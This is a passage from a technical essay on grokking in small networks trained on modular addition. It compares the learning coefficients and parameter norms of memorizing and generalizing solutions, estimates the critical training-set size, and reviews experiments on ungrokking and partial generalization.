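The model reproduces both scaling laws and gives another reason why the number of rule circuits hardly affects the estimate. It does not explain why the slope for memorizing is 1. Vaintrob assumes that storing a yes-or-no answer takes one bit, and deliberately ignores constant factors and logarithms. Naming one of 25 possible answers takes log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. The model therefore predicts that the cost of memorizing is proportional to the number of examples, but it does not predict the constant.

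The calculation also holds only for the first few stored examples. If the network has already stored m of the N examples, each remaining one makes up 1/(N − m) of the remaining loss, so the ratio falls to N − m and approaches zero as m approaches N. Vaintrob acknowledges that stored examples combine by addition, whereas in the model, improvements multiply.

Once the network has stored every example, it can lower the loss further only by storing the answers more precisely. Suppose the loss is squared error and each example depends on one adjustable value of its own. Each value then adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient λ, so for N examples λ = N/2 and the effective dimension, 2λ, is N. Panickssery and Vaintrob found a slope of one, which matches this estimate if they plotted the effective dimension. If they plotted λ instead, each example used about two effective dimensions.

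In the bucket model, the estimate λ̂ also depends on the sampler's temperature. Raising the temperature adds noise, which destroys the least efficient circuits first. Stored examples disappear before rule circuits because they gain less per unit of complexity. As the temperature rises, λ̂ should stay nearly flat over long stretches and jump whenever noise has destroyed all the circuits of one efficiency. According to *Memorization-generalization in practice*, the usual measurements are made just above the temperature at which stored examples disappear, so they capture the least efficient circuit that is still more efficient than memorizing.

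An estimate of λ made at a finite temperature can change with the temperature. One reader of the post objected that changing the temperature only multiplies the loss by a constant, which cannot change λ, but this is true only of the exact coefficient. If a network has learned the rule but still stores some examples, the estimate could therefore reflect either the rule or the stored examples, depending on the settings.

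### Formulas for a network that squares its inputs

Cullen and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of K units, trained with squared error. It receives a pair (a, b) as 2p numbers, all zero except for a 1 marking a and a 1 marking b. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and squares it. The output is

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ (wⱼ · x)²,

where wⱼ holds the 2p input weights of unit j and vⱼ holds its p output weights.

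For the generalizing solution, they count how many independent ways there are to change this function. Each unit has 3p weights. Doubling its input weights and dividing its output weights by four changes nothing, and in general one direction per unit is redundant in this way. That leaves 3p − 1 directions per unit. If the directions of different units are all independent, the total is K(3p − 1) and

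λ = ½K(3p − 1).

The derivation assumes that no unit has zero weights and that the units are not specially related to one another. It also requires K(3p − 1) to be smaller than p²(2p + 1), the number of coefficients in p general quadratic functions of 2p inputs. This condition holds for p = 53 and K = 1,024, where the two numbers are 161,792 and 300,563.

For the memorizing solution, Cullen and colleagues freeze the input weights at their random starting values and train only the output weights. This approximates early training, when the output layer fits the examples before the hidden layer has changed much. The hidden layer then supplies K fixed features, and training reduces to linear regression with p outputs. For each output, the number of constrained directions equals the rank of F, where F is the matrix with one row per example and one column per feature. Each constrained direction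 contributes 1/2 to λ, so λ is ½p times the rank of F.

A hidden unit with random weights produces a random column of F. If l is the dimension of the space that such columns can span, K random columns have rank min(l, K) with probability one. This gives

λ = ½p · min(l, K).

Cullen and colleagues show that l is at least 2p − 1, the rank of the input data, but do not calculate it exactly. The rank is one less than the number of inputs, 2p, because the p numbers that mark a always have the same sum as the p numbers that mark b. For K between 2p − 1 and p², they conclude that λ lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the range is about 2,783 to 27,136.

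### How the memorizing cost depends on N

The premise that memorizing becomes more complex with more examples depends on l, a dimension that Cullen and colleagues do not determine. Their appendix gives min(N, p(2p − 1)) as an upper bound on l. For p = 53, p(2p − 1) is 5,565, more than the 2,809 cells in the whole table, so the bound is always N.

For this input format, l is in fact exactly N. Suppose a hidden unit gives weight s to the number a and weight t to the number b. Its feature for the cell (a, b) is

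(s + t)² = s² + 2st + t².

The product st pairs the weight of a with the weight of b, so it occurs in only one cell of the table. No fixed combination of the other cells can cancel it for all choices of weights, and so every distinct training cell adds a dimension. The formula becomes

λ = ½p · min(N, K).

| N, for p = 53 and K = 1,024 | Share of the table | λ of the memorizing solution |
|---|---|---|
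| 105 | 3.7% | 2,783 |
| 500 | 17.8% | 13,250 |
| 1,024 | 36.5% | 27,136 |
| 1,124 | 40% | 27,136 |
| 2,809 | 100% | 27,136 |

Each new example adds p/2, or 26.5, to the memorizing solution's learning coefficient until the number of examples reaches the number of hidden units. The low end of the published range corresponds to a training set of only 105 cells, and the formula gives the high end at 40% of the table, the default in Cullen and colleagues' experiments.

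This supports the premise for N below K, but the published proof shows something slightly different because it averages over the whole table instead of the training cells. That sets N to p², so the result is ½pK for every size of training set. The result grows with N only when the average covers the training cells alone.

λ stops growing at the same point where frozen features can no longer memorize. With K features, the output layer can fit arbitrary answers to at most K examples. At 1,124 examples, a network with 1,024 frozen units leaves some error, so a network that fits them all must have adjusted its hidden weights too, and the frozen-feature formula no longer gives its coefficient. If the training outputs can vary independently, the coefficient reaches the Jacobian-rank bound, which is about 29,800 for 1,124 examples.

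The slope of p/2 per example, which is 12.5 at p = 25, is also much larger than the slope of one that Panickssery and Vaintrob measured. The formula includes a direction for each of the p outputs, even if the loss curves only weakly along it, because squared error penalizes a deviation in any output. The measured slope comes from a different network and a finite noise level, so it need not match the formula.

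### How many hidden units the rule uses

Taken at face value, the formulas put the two solutions in the wrong order. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the generic value for the generalizing solution is 80,896, about three times the highest value for memorizing. In the training-set reading, the rank bound limits the generalizing solution to 29,800, the same as memorizing. Even so, the formulas give no advantage to a generalizing solution that fully uses all 1,024 units.

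If the trained network's rule effectively uses only K_eff distinct units, Cullen and colleagues replace K with K_eff and obtain ½K_eff(3p − 1).

| Distinct units used by the rule | λ by the formula, p = 53 |
|---|---|
| 35 | 2,765 |
| 100 | 7,900 |
| 343 | 27,097 |
| 344 | 27,176 |
| 1,024 | 80,896 |

The rule has a lower coefficient than the memorizing value of 27,136 only if it uses at most 343 units. For large p, this limit is close to a third of K. The limit falls to 35 units when the comparison is with the lowest memorizing value, 2,783. Whether the rule is simpler therefore depends on how the trained network distributes the computation, which the formula does not predict.

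*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that this distribution can vary widely. It compares networks that learn modular addition under different learning rules, which determine how much each neuron changes. The same periodic computation appeared in circuits that ranged from a small group of neurons to nearly the whole layer. The circuit's effective size depended strongly on the learning rule and little on the random seed. If λ follows the number of units in use, two networks can compute the same function by the same method and have quite different values of λ, and training affects which value a network ends up with.

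A small K_eff does not guarantee the expected order, because spare units can also raise λ. The formula with K_eff describes a network with only K_eff units. In a wider network, the remaining units may have zero weights, but those weights can still vary during sampling and under the posterior. A spare unit with small output weights v and small input weights w adds an amount of order |v|²|w|⁴ to the loss. Such a unit can raise λ by as much as (2p − 1)/4, or 26.25 for p = 53. Suppose the rule uses 100 units and the other 924 are spare. The units in use contribute 7,900 and the spare ones up to 24,255, so these counts do not rule out a total above 27,136. The actual total may be much lower, since the units in use may already cover some of the changes a spare unit could make.

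The structure of a trained solution can instead lower the coefficient. The formula assumes units in general position, but units that implement trigonometric identities are related to one another, and Cullen and colleagues note that such relations can bring the coefficient below the generic value. Results for similar networks suggest that the difference can be substantial. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer, counting the input and output as layers, and derives a bound on λ that covers certain singular points of the set of solutions. An earlier bound applied only at smooth points and was in some cases far from the known coefficients.

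The two formulas also describe different models. In the memorizing formula only the 54,272 output weights can change, while in the generalizing formula all 162,816 weights can. Freezing two-thirds of the parameters removes directions in which the loss could rise, which can make the learning coefficient λ for memorizing look lower than it is in the full network. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) treats the two cases separately. When the hidden layer also learns, there is an algorithm for calculating λ, but how λ depends on network size is not known in general. The paper gives an upper bound on λ that is tight for networks with one input and one output.

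Lakkapragada had a similar difficulty with a regression task built from sine waves. The memorizing model was a wide ReLU network, and the generalizing model was a linear model with sine and cosine inputs. The ReLU network had the lower estimated learning coefficient, though Lakkapragada reports this only in a footnote, without the data. The result does not contradict the grokking argument, which is about two solutions within a single network.

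### Does a wider network make the rule more costly?

Cullen and colleagues varied p and K, each with the other held fixed, and estimated the trained network's learning coefficient λ. The estimates rose linearly with p and with K, although networks of every width eventually generalized. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a wide network is not simply a narrow one with redundant units added, since λ̂ would then have stayed about the same as K increased.

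The formula predicts this linear growth, but the growth does not confirm the formula's constant. The sampler used nβ = 30 and a pull toward the trained parameters of γ = 5. With the roughly 1,124 examples in the default setting, β = 1/log n would give nβ = 160, so the sampler was considerably hotter than under that choice. At the settings used, a direction of curvature h contributes ½ · 30h/(30h + 5) to the estimate, which is close to 3h when h is well below 1/6. A wider network could therefore have a higher estimate because its many weakly curved directions have more total curvature, even if it has no more strongly curved directions.

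The runs were also short. Each of three chains took 600 samples after discarding 100 steps, with a step size of 0.0001. In the standard form of the sampler, a direction held in place only by the pull needs about 4,000 steps to settle, so the samples would not have spread out fully along weakly curved directions. Cullen and colleagues kept the settings the same across runs and rely on the trends instead of the absolute values.

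Panickssery and Vaintrob found a much weaker effect of width. Their largest network had more than three times as many parameters as their smallest, and its estimates were only slightly higher.

| | Panickssery and Vaintrob | Cullen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | GELU | squaring |
| Growth of λ̂ with p, after learning the rule | linear, about 8p | linear |
| Growth of λ̂ with network size | slight, less than proportional | proportional to width |

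Both groups find that the learning coefficient of the rule rises with p, but they disagree about whether it depends mainly on the rule or on the network. Their networks, training, and sampling all differed, so the disagreement could have several causes. One possible cause is the number of units that take part in the computation. If squaring networks spread the rule over more units as they get wider, while GELU networks keep it concentrated in a few, both results could be correct.

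The premise that the generalizing solution has a constant λ means only that λ doesn't depend on N. It could still hold if λ grew with the network's width, but that growth would change the comparison with memorizing. In the frozen-feature formula, memorizing N examples has a λ of ½pN at any width, as long as N is below K. If the generalizing solution's λ grows in proportion to K, a wider network must be trained on more examples before memorizing becomes the more complex solution. If that λ barely changes with width, as Panickssery and Vaintrob found, a wider network needs about the same number of examples.

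## Deriving a critical dataset size

The argument for a critical dataset size has five premises:

1. Both solutions fit the training set equally well.
2. The λ of the memorizing solution grows with N.
3. The λ of the generalizing solution does not grow with N.
4. The preferred phase is the one with the lower free energy.
5. Training reaches the preferred phase.

If all five premises hold, there is a dataset size N* above which networks learn the rule and below which they memorize. The measured learning coefficients allow a rough estimate of N*, but some premises matter more than others.

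### Which premises the argument needs

When a memorizing and a generalizing solution have comparable training loss, the loss terms in their free energies roughly cancel. Cullen and colleagues note that the free energies then differ by about (λ_mem − λ_gen) log n, where λ_mem and λ_gen are the learning coefficients of the memorizing and generalizing solutions.

A published calculation for modular addition shows what can happen without equal fit. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, replace the network with a simpler model that has a p × p grid of coefficients, one for each pair of frequencies. Memorizing uses the whole grid, so they give it a λ of p²/2. The rule for addition uses only the diagonal, which gives a λ of p/2. They also suppose that memorizing leaves no training loss, while the rule still has a loss of ε per example. If the model's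 complexity penalty matches these coefficients, the free energies are

F_mem = ½p² ln n and F_gen = nε + ½p ln n.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the preference moves from memorizing to the rule as n increases. If ε is fixed, their formulas imply the opposite. For p = 97 and ε = 1:

| n | F_mem | F_gen | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 43,330 | 10,447 | rule |
| 100,000 | 54,163 | 100,558 | memorizing |

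The two free energies are equal near n = 50,400. Beyond that point, the rule's extra loss outweighs the advantage of its lower complexity. Zhang and colleagues call ε transient and use n loosely to mean training progress. If ε shrinks to zero during training, the rule does end up with the lower free energy, but the falling loss causes the switch rather than the growth of n.

The same model shows why λ_mem has to grow with N. Its memorizing solution has a λ of p²/2 no matter how many examples it stores. When ε is zero, the rule has the lower free energy at every training set size, so there is no critical size. Zhang and colleagues offer the model only as a source of hypotheses about real networks, and they acknowledge that its sharp switch comes from a penalty they built in.

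λ_gen can grow with N, as long as it grows more slowly than λ_mem. Suppose λ_mem = N and λ_gen = 8p + sN for some slope s. The two are equal at the critical size N = 8p/(1 − s). For p = 113, this is 904 if s = 0, 1,004 if s = 0.1, and 1,808 if s = 0.5. There is no critical size if s is 1 or more.

λ_gen does grow with N when N is very small. With 113 training cells at p = 113, about 15 of the 113 numbers appear in no cell, and the network can change how it represents them without affecting the training loss. With 452 cells, the expected number missing is only 0.03. λ_gen could therefore level off by about N = 4p, although having every number appear once may not be enough.

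By the definition of free energy, a Bayesian posterior gives more probability to phases with lower free energy. But this applies to the full free energy, and λ log n is only one part of it.

The premise about training connects the posterior to real networks. Without it, N* would still exist as a property of the posterior, but we could not use it to determine which networks grok. Training can differ from the posterior. For example, the posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon, but Chen and colleagues did not observe this transition during training.

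### Equating the coefficients

The simplest estimate of N* is the training set size at which the two learning coefficients are equal. The sampling estimates for GELU networks were about 8p for the rule and about one unit per stored example. Setting N equal to 8p gives

N* = 8p,

or 904 examples for p = 113. As a fraction of the table, this is 8/p.

This approach has the advantage of using the same method for both coefficients. If the published values are really 2λ, both coefficients are half the published values and N* stays the same. The value of n does not affect N* either, because log n multiplies both coefficients.

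The main weakness is extrapolation, since the estimates for memorizing solutions are reliable only up to p = 25 and 500 examples. The formula also ignores the constant offset in these estimates, and an offset of 50 would lower N* by 50. The slope of one unit per example is also an assumption when p is fixed.

Small differences in fit have little effect on this estimate. If the rule's training loss is higher by δ per example, and n = N, the free energies are equal when

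(N − 8p) ln N = Nδ.

For p = 113, a loss difference of 0.1 between the two solutions raises N* from 904 to 917, and a difference of 1 raises it to 1,056. The loss matters much less here than in the model of Zhang and colleagues because λ_mem, the learning coefficient of the memorizing solution, also grows with the training set. The two solutions therefore need to fit the data only about equally well, provided that λ_mem does grow this way.

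### Comparing the evidence

One can also compare the two solutions by their evidence, the probability each assigns to the training answers, averaged over the prior. Free energy is minus the logarithm of the evidence. The free energy of storing N arbitrary answers is at least N ln p on average, and this lower bound can replace the measured value.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use the same quantity as a baseline. They compare a trained model with a null model that gives every class equal probability, and trust the trained model only if its evidence is higher. In one test, they trained a logistic regression with 785 parameters on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. The null model's free energy was 800 ln 2, or about 555.

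With weak regularization, the regression could fit the 800 labels perfectly even after Smith and Le randomized them. For the random labels, its evidence was lower than the null model's at every regularization strength they tried, but for the true labels it was higher over a range of strengths. Smith and Le could therefore use the evidence to distinguish a learned pattern from memorized labels with only the training set.

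For modular addition, take N ln p as the cost of storing and λ ln N as the cost of the rule, with λ = 8p. The costs are equal when

N ln p = 8p ln N.

This equation has two solutions. One is just above N = 1, where ln N is almost zero and the formula for the rule does not apply. The other is the critical size, which the table compares with the result of equating the coefficients.

| p | N* from equal coefficients | Share of table | N* from equal evidence | Share of table |
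|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 424 | 15.1% | 700 | 24.9% |
| 97 | 776 | 8.2% | 1,203 | 12.8% |
| 113 | 904 | 7.1% | 1,383 | 10.8% |

These are worked estimates based on published measurements. The researchers who made the measurements did not publish them as predictions.

The evidence comparison gives a larger N* because each memorized example adds less to the free energy. If λ_mem = N, the free energy of memorizing is N ln N, or ln N per example. In the evidence comparison, each example adds only ln p, which is smaller because N is greater than p at the critical size. It therefore takes more examples for the free energy of memorizing to reach that of the rule. The ratio ln N/ln p is 1.65 for p = 53 and 1.53 for p = 113, which accounts for the whole difference between the estimates.

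The figure of ln p per example is a minimum, and a real network may store answers less efficiently. If storage takes 20% more than the minimum, N* for p = 113 falls from 1,383 to about 1,119.

Guessing also has a free energy of N ln p, so below N* the evidence shows only that the posterior does not favor the rule, not that it favors memorizing over guessing. The comparison between memorizing and the rule still applies to a network that has fit its training set, because that network is no longer guessing.

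The evidence comparison is more sensitive to the size of the rule's coefficient. It sets that coefficient against ln p, which does not change with the convention used to report λ̂. If the published 8p is really 2λ, then λ is 4p and N* is much lower. Equating the coefficients avoids this problem, but that estimate also halves if the rule's cost is half as large relative to storing. This could happen in a network that learned only the smallest circuit for the task. For p = 113:

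| Coefficient of the rule | N* from equal coefficients | N* from equal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 8p | 904 (7.1%) | 1,383 (10.8%) |
| 4p | 452 (3.5%) | 614 (4.8%) |

The estimates for a single task thus differ by a factor of three, from 452 to 1,383 examples. They do not account for the terms that the formulas leave out.

### What the omitted terms could change

The free-energy formula omits a constant and a term for the multiplicity m, which Lau and colleagues give as −(m − 1) log log n. How much such terms shift the critical size depends on how quickly the rule's advantage grows near it. In the evidence comparison for p = 113, each additional example adds ln 113, or about 4.73, to the penalty for storing and 904/N, or about 0.65, to the penalty for the rule, so the rule's advantage grows by about 4.1 per example.

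Omitting a term of 4.1 from the rule's free energy shifts N* by about one example, and omitting a term of 100 shifts it by about 25. Raising the multiplicity m by one shifts N* by only about half an example, because log log N is about 2 at N = 1,383.

Constants had a larger relative effect in the small network that Chen and colleagues studied. They find the critical n by solving

nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0,

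where Δc is the difference between the constant terms. For one transition, from a four-sided arrangement to the pentagon, including the constants moved the predicted n from 327 to 380.

If the training losses are equal and the coefficients are fixed, this equation gives n = exp(−Δc/Δλ), so the critical n is extremely sensitive to the constants. For example, if the rule's λ is lower by 100, the critical n is about 148 when the constants favor memorizing by 500, and about 22,000 when they favor it by 1,000. When the penalty for storing grows with N, the same change in the constants changes N* far less.

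The more serious problem is that the "constant" can grow with the number of parameters the rule has to tune. Smith and Le approximate the loss near a minimum as a bowl. Their formula adds a cost of ½ ln(H/g) for each direction, where H is the curvature of the total loss and g is the precision of the prior, which measures how tightly the prior holds parameters near zero. The total loss is a sum over N examples, so H = Nh, where h is the average curvature per example. The cost of one direction is then

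½ ln N + ½ ln(h/g).

With 2λ such directions, the first part adds up to λ ln N. The second part adds up to λ ln ρ, where ρ is the geometric mean of h/g, so it is proportional to λ but does not depend on N. The estimates above leave out the second part, which amounts to assuming ρ = 1.

| ρ, for p = 113 and λ = 904 | N* from equal evidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 849 |
| 1 | 1,383 |
| 10 | 1,882 |

Changing the typical curvature or the prior precision by a factor of ten shifts N* by about 500 examples. The learning coefficient does not determine ρ, so measuring λ more accurately would not remove this uncertainty.

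The experiment with handwritten digits shows that the prior can change the result of a model comparison on real data. With weak regularization, which corresponds to a broad prior, the regression generalized well from the true labels, but its evidence was still far below the null model's. With stronger regularization, its evidence was higher than the null model's on the same 800 images.

Interchangeable hidden units lower the free energy of the generalizing solution because, as Smith and Le point out, rearranging them gives equivalent minima that must all be counted. If the solution uses 100 distinct units in a network of 1,024, the number of ways to place them lowers its free energy by about 688. For p = 113, this reduces N* from 1,383 to about 1,212. The free energy of the memorizing solution needs no such correction, since its lower bound, N ln p, already averages over the whole prior.

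### What the estimates predict

Despite this uncertainty, the argument makes several predictions that do not require an exact value of N*.

**The critical training fraction should fall as p rises.** If the rule's λ is proportional to p, setting the coefficients equal makes N* proportional to p too. In the evidence comparison, N* grows slightly more slowly, roughly as p^0.9 between p = 53 and p = 113. The table has p² cells, so in both cases the critical fraction falls by a little more than half over this range. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) describes the threshold as a critical data ratio. A ratio that did not change with p would contradict both estimates.

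N* is larger than the table itself for p below 8 when the coefficients are equal and for p below 16 when the evidence is equal. At p = 17, the evidence comparison still requires about 93% of the cells. By this argument, the posterior never favors the rule for the smallest moduli, although the exact cutoff depends on the rule's coefficient and the omitted terms.

**More possible answers should lower N*, if the cost of the rule stays the same.** With A possible answers, storing costs at least ln A per example. In modular addition A equals p, so changing the modulus also changes the cost of the rule. An experimenter could separate the two by keeping p = 113 and asking only for some feature of the remainder, such as whether it is less than 57. If the rule's λ stayed at 904, the evidence comparison would give:

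| Possible answers | Minimum cost per stored example | N* | Share of table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 12,280 | 96% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 3,164 | 25% |
| 113 | 4.73 | 1,383 | 11% |

The rule's λ would probably not stay exactly constant, because a network with fewer answers needs fewer output weights, but this experiment could still help distinguish the two ways of estimating N*. The measured slope stayed near one unit per example as the number of answers rose from 5 to 25. If the slope does not depend on the number of answers, equating the coefficients gives the same N* in every row.

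The change from memorizing to the rule should be sharp. For p = 113, just two examples beyond the critical size make the evidence favor the rule by more than 3,000 to 1. The predicted transition spans only a few examples, although its location is uncertain by hundreds. Networks that partly generalize over a wide range of training set sizes would therefore be hard to explain by the posterior preference alone.

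N* should not depend on training time or learning rate. The free energy contains the number of examples but not the number of optimization steps. Longer training may therefore give more networks time to reach the preferred solution, but it should not change which solution is preferred. If the measured threshold keeps falling as training continues, the earlier measurements reflected how long the networks took to learn rather than the critical size.

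Existing experiments suggest that training does not always reach the preferred solution. Only about a third of the networks that Lakkapragada trained grokked, although their training sets of about 1,124 examples were well above both estimates for p = 53 (424 and 700). The others may have needed more training time, or the estimates may be too low for those networks.

The effect of the learning rate is harder to reconcile with the premise that training reaches the preferred phase. Tian trained networks on 3,225 examples, about 20% of the table for a modulus of 127. This is more than either critical size given by the formulas, 1,016 and about 1,540. With the Adam optimizer, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to generalizing solutions, while 0.005 led to solutions that did not generalize. The training set was the same size in each case, so a critical dataset size cannot explain the difference.

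**The threshold should be the same in both directions.** The posterior does not depend on where training started. If a network has learned the rule and training continues on fewer than N* examples, it should eventually return to memorizing. A network that has memorized should switch to the rule once its training set exceeds the same N*. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) also predict the return to memorizing, which they call "ungrokking", but their argument is based on parameter norm instead of λ. If the thresholds differ in the two directions, at least one group of networks has stayed in a solution that is less probable under the posterior.

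## The parameter-norm version of the argument and its tests

Varma and colleagues argue for a critical dataset size in the same way, but they measure complexity by the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of squared parameters). They also tested their version by varying N with p fixed, which neither group that studied λ in modular addition did.

### Circuit efficiency

They use "circuit" to mean any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, the scores a network gives the possible answers before converting them into probabilities. To compare two circuits, they scale both to the same average logit and call the one with the lower parameter norm more efficient.

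Once a network has fit its examples, it can still lower the cross-entropy by increasing its logits. This usually takes larger parameters, which weight decay penalizes. An efficient circuit produces larger logits for the same penalty, so the network can lower its total loss by moving norm from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one.

Grokking also requires that the generalizing circuit be learned more slowly than the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which the two circuits are fixed lookup tables with adjustable strengths. Test loss fell after a delay when the generalizing circuit was more efficient but slower to learn, fell immediately when both circuits were learned at the same speed, and never fell when the generalizing circuit was less efficient.

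To bring in dataset size, Varma and colleagues compare a network trained on N examples with one trained on the same examples plus one more. On average, the second network should not be more efficient, because it would then have been a better solution for the original N examples too. The effect of the extra example depends on whether the first network already predicts it:

- If it does, the loss barely changes, the same network remains a good solution, and efficiency stays the same.
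- If it does not, training has to spend more norm on correcting the answer, and efficiency falls.

A generalizing circuit produces the correct output for every new example, so the parameter norm it needs to produce a given logit stays constant as the training set size N grows. The norm a memorizing circuit needs rises with N, because it produces the wrong output for nearly all new examples until it has been trained on them.

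The two norms can cross only if memorizing needs less norm than generalizing when N is small. Varma and colleagues find this intuitive for fewer than about five examples. For such small datasets, exact values of λ give only a tie, but norm can favor memorizing outright, since a few stored answers may need much less norm than a complete circuit for the rule. Varma and colleagues also note that if a task has few possible inputs, the rule may never become more efficient than memorizing, even when the dataset includes every input.

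The critical size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, α, because α multiplies the squared norms of both circuits. Varma and colleagues prove a version of this for circuits that give identical logits on the training set. They assume that multiplying a circuit's output by w multiplies its norm by w^(1/κ), with the same κ for every circuit. If κ is at least 2, the lowest total loss gives all the weight to the most efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, each circuit gets a weight proportional to

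P^(−2κ/(2−κ)),

where P is its norm at the standard scale. For κ = 1.2 the exponent is −3, so a circuit with half the norm gets eight times the weight. The ratio does not contain α. Stronger weight decay may make grokking faster, but it should not change which circuit ends up stronger.

This independence can fail if the circuits scale differently. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, solve a model with one informative feature of small amplitude ε and d random features that allow it to memorize. The coefficient of the informative feature is a product of two parameters, while each random feature has only one. At the minimum of the total loss, the model uses the informative feature only if α is below εq, where q is the share of the variation in the labels that the random features cannot fit. With n examples and weak decay, q is about 1 − d/n, so the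 critical size is roughly

n = d/(1 − α/ε).

For 360 random features, the critical dataset size is 400 examples if α is a tenth of ε, and 720 if α is half of ε. The critical size may therefore depend on weight decay in some networks but not in others.

### How norm differs from the learning coefficient

The norm of a solution is its distance from the origin of parameter space, while λ is a volume exponent that depends on the shape of the loss around the solution.

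Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the norm but not λ. If the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, their norm is about 1.4. If they are 10 and 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the norm is about 10. Two solutions can also have the same norm and different values of λ. The loss x²y⁴ is zero at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both have norm 1. Near (1, 0) the loss grows as y⁴, so λ is 1/4, while near (0, 1) it grows as x², so λ is 1/2.

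Parameter norm and λ can also rank solutions in opposite orders. In the one-parameter model that Lau and colleagues constructed, w = 0 gives a random lookup table with λ = 1/16, and w = 1 gives the identity function with λ = 1/2. The lookup table has both the lower norm and the lower λ. If we use u = 1 − w as the parameter instead, the identity function has the lower norm, but both values of λ stay the same. The rankings then disagree because λ, unlike the norm, is unchanged by any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse.

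The parameter norm and the learning coefficient λ both contribute to the Bayesian free energy. Daniel Filan, interviewing Varma on his podcast AXRP (2024), pointed out that penalizing the squared norm is like using a Gaussian prior. With prior precision g, a solution of norm P has an extra free energy of ½gP², which is part of the constant term that λ log n leaves out. If g = 1, norms of 30 and 40 differ by 350 in free energy, about as much as a difference of 50 in λ at n = 1,000. A solution with a lower λ could therefore have a higher free energy than one with a lower norm. Varma said he knew too little about singular learning theory to compare the two accounts.

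### Measuring the efficiency of each circuit

Varma and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, whose table has 12,769 cells. The network had a width of 128, four attention heads, and 512 hidden neurons. They minimized cross-entropy loss with AdamW, an optimizer that includes weight decay, and used the whole training set at every step.

To obtain networks that only memorized, Varma and colleagues gave the training examples random labels. To obtain networks that only generalized, they trained on large parts of the real table and kept the networks in which the trigonometric method accounted for more than 95% of the norm of the logits. This check is strict because the logits for all cells and answers form a list of 113³ numbers, about 1.44 million, while the trigonometric method can produce only combinations of 56 fixed patterns.

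They then varied the random seed, the weight decay, and the number of examples, and grouped the runs by the size of the correct logit. Among networks with similar logits, the parameter norm rose with the number of examples in those that memorized but stayed flat in those that generalized.

However, the generalizing networks behind the flat result were all trained on large datasets, so the experiment does not directly measure the rule's efficiency near or below the critical size. It also measures only the parameter norm, and λ could behave differently.

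Efficiency varied widely between runs, especially for memorizing networks, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues suggest that the random starting point determines which version of a circuit the network learns. Networks that learn the rule can use different frequencies, which may differ in efficiency. Each run would then have its own critical dataset size.

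Varma and colleagues also made a more specific prediction, that norm and logits would follow the power law from their simulation. In an online discussion of the paper, they say that nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict it. They add that networks trained on random labels may differ from the memorizing part of a network that groks. In the AXRP interview, Varma calls the assumption of independent circuits "completely unrealistic", because much of a network's norm comes from the same weights when it memorizes and when it later generalizes. The experiments thus support the direction of the effect better than they support the equations.

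### Cutting back the training set

Varma and colleagues tested for ungrokking, the predicted return to memorizing when a network trains on too few examples. They trained networks on the full table until test accuracy reached 100%, then continued training on a subset. The subset contained no new examples, so the networks could not lose the rule by learning a different task.

Networks trained further on small subsets fell to near-zero test accuracy while still getting every training example right. On larger subsets they kept the rule. The change between these outcomes was sharp, and some networks at intermediate sizes settled at middling test accuracy.

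Ungrokking is hard to explain if grokking is only the slow discovery of a good representation, because these networks already had one. It also counts against the idea that networks wander at random between solutions, because grokked networks kept the rule when Varma and colleagues continued training them on unchanged data, often for much longer than grokking had taken. But ungrokking does not favor norm over λ, because any complexity measure that is lower for memorizing than for generalizing on small training sets would predict it.

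In a more specific test, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a range of weight-decay strengths, and the curves of final test accuracy against subset size almost coincided. This agrees with their argument that α cancels.

The Bayesian estimate does not predict this as directly. In the evidence comparison for p = 113, a tenfold change in prior precision moves N* by about 500 examples. If weight decay changed only the prior precision, a wide enough range of strengths should have separated the curves. But weight decay may also change the curvature, since stronger decay leaves smaller logits and a higher training loss. The estimate depends on the ratio of curvature to prior precision, so the two effects could partly cancel.

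Varma and colleagues also tried nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and tables of permutations. They trained on each full table, then on a subset of it for 100,000 steps. Test accuracy fell below 100% in many cases, often to nearly zero, and for most tasks the strength of weight decay did not affect the subset size at which it fell.

### Partial generalization

Varma and colleagues also looked for semi-grokking, in which test accuracy rises only partway, long after the network has fit its training set. Their theory allows this but doesn't require it. Two circuits with similar efficiency should both remain in the network if κ is below 2, but one should take over completely if κ is 2 or more.

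Semi-grokking is hard to produce because the critical size varies with the random seed and networks take extremely long to grok on small training sets. Varma and colleagues therefore trained ten networks at each of 20 training set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, somewhat above their estimate of the typical critical size, hoping that a few would happen to have evenly matched circuits. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully.

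This can be slow. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million passes and stayed there for another 10 million. The norm then dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had found a more efficient version of the rule. Much later the test loss rose again, and they cannot explain why.

Lasting mixtures do not fit the simple picture of a posterior that switches sharply from one phase to another. One could treat each mixture as its own phase, but the critical size would then no longer be the point where two phases meet. The six runs are weak evidence that mixtures last, because Varma and colleagues expect many of the partial generalizers would have generalized fully with more training.

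### Two thresholds for the same task

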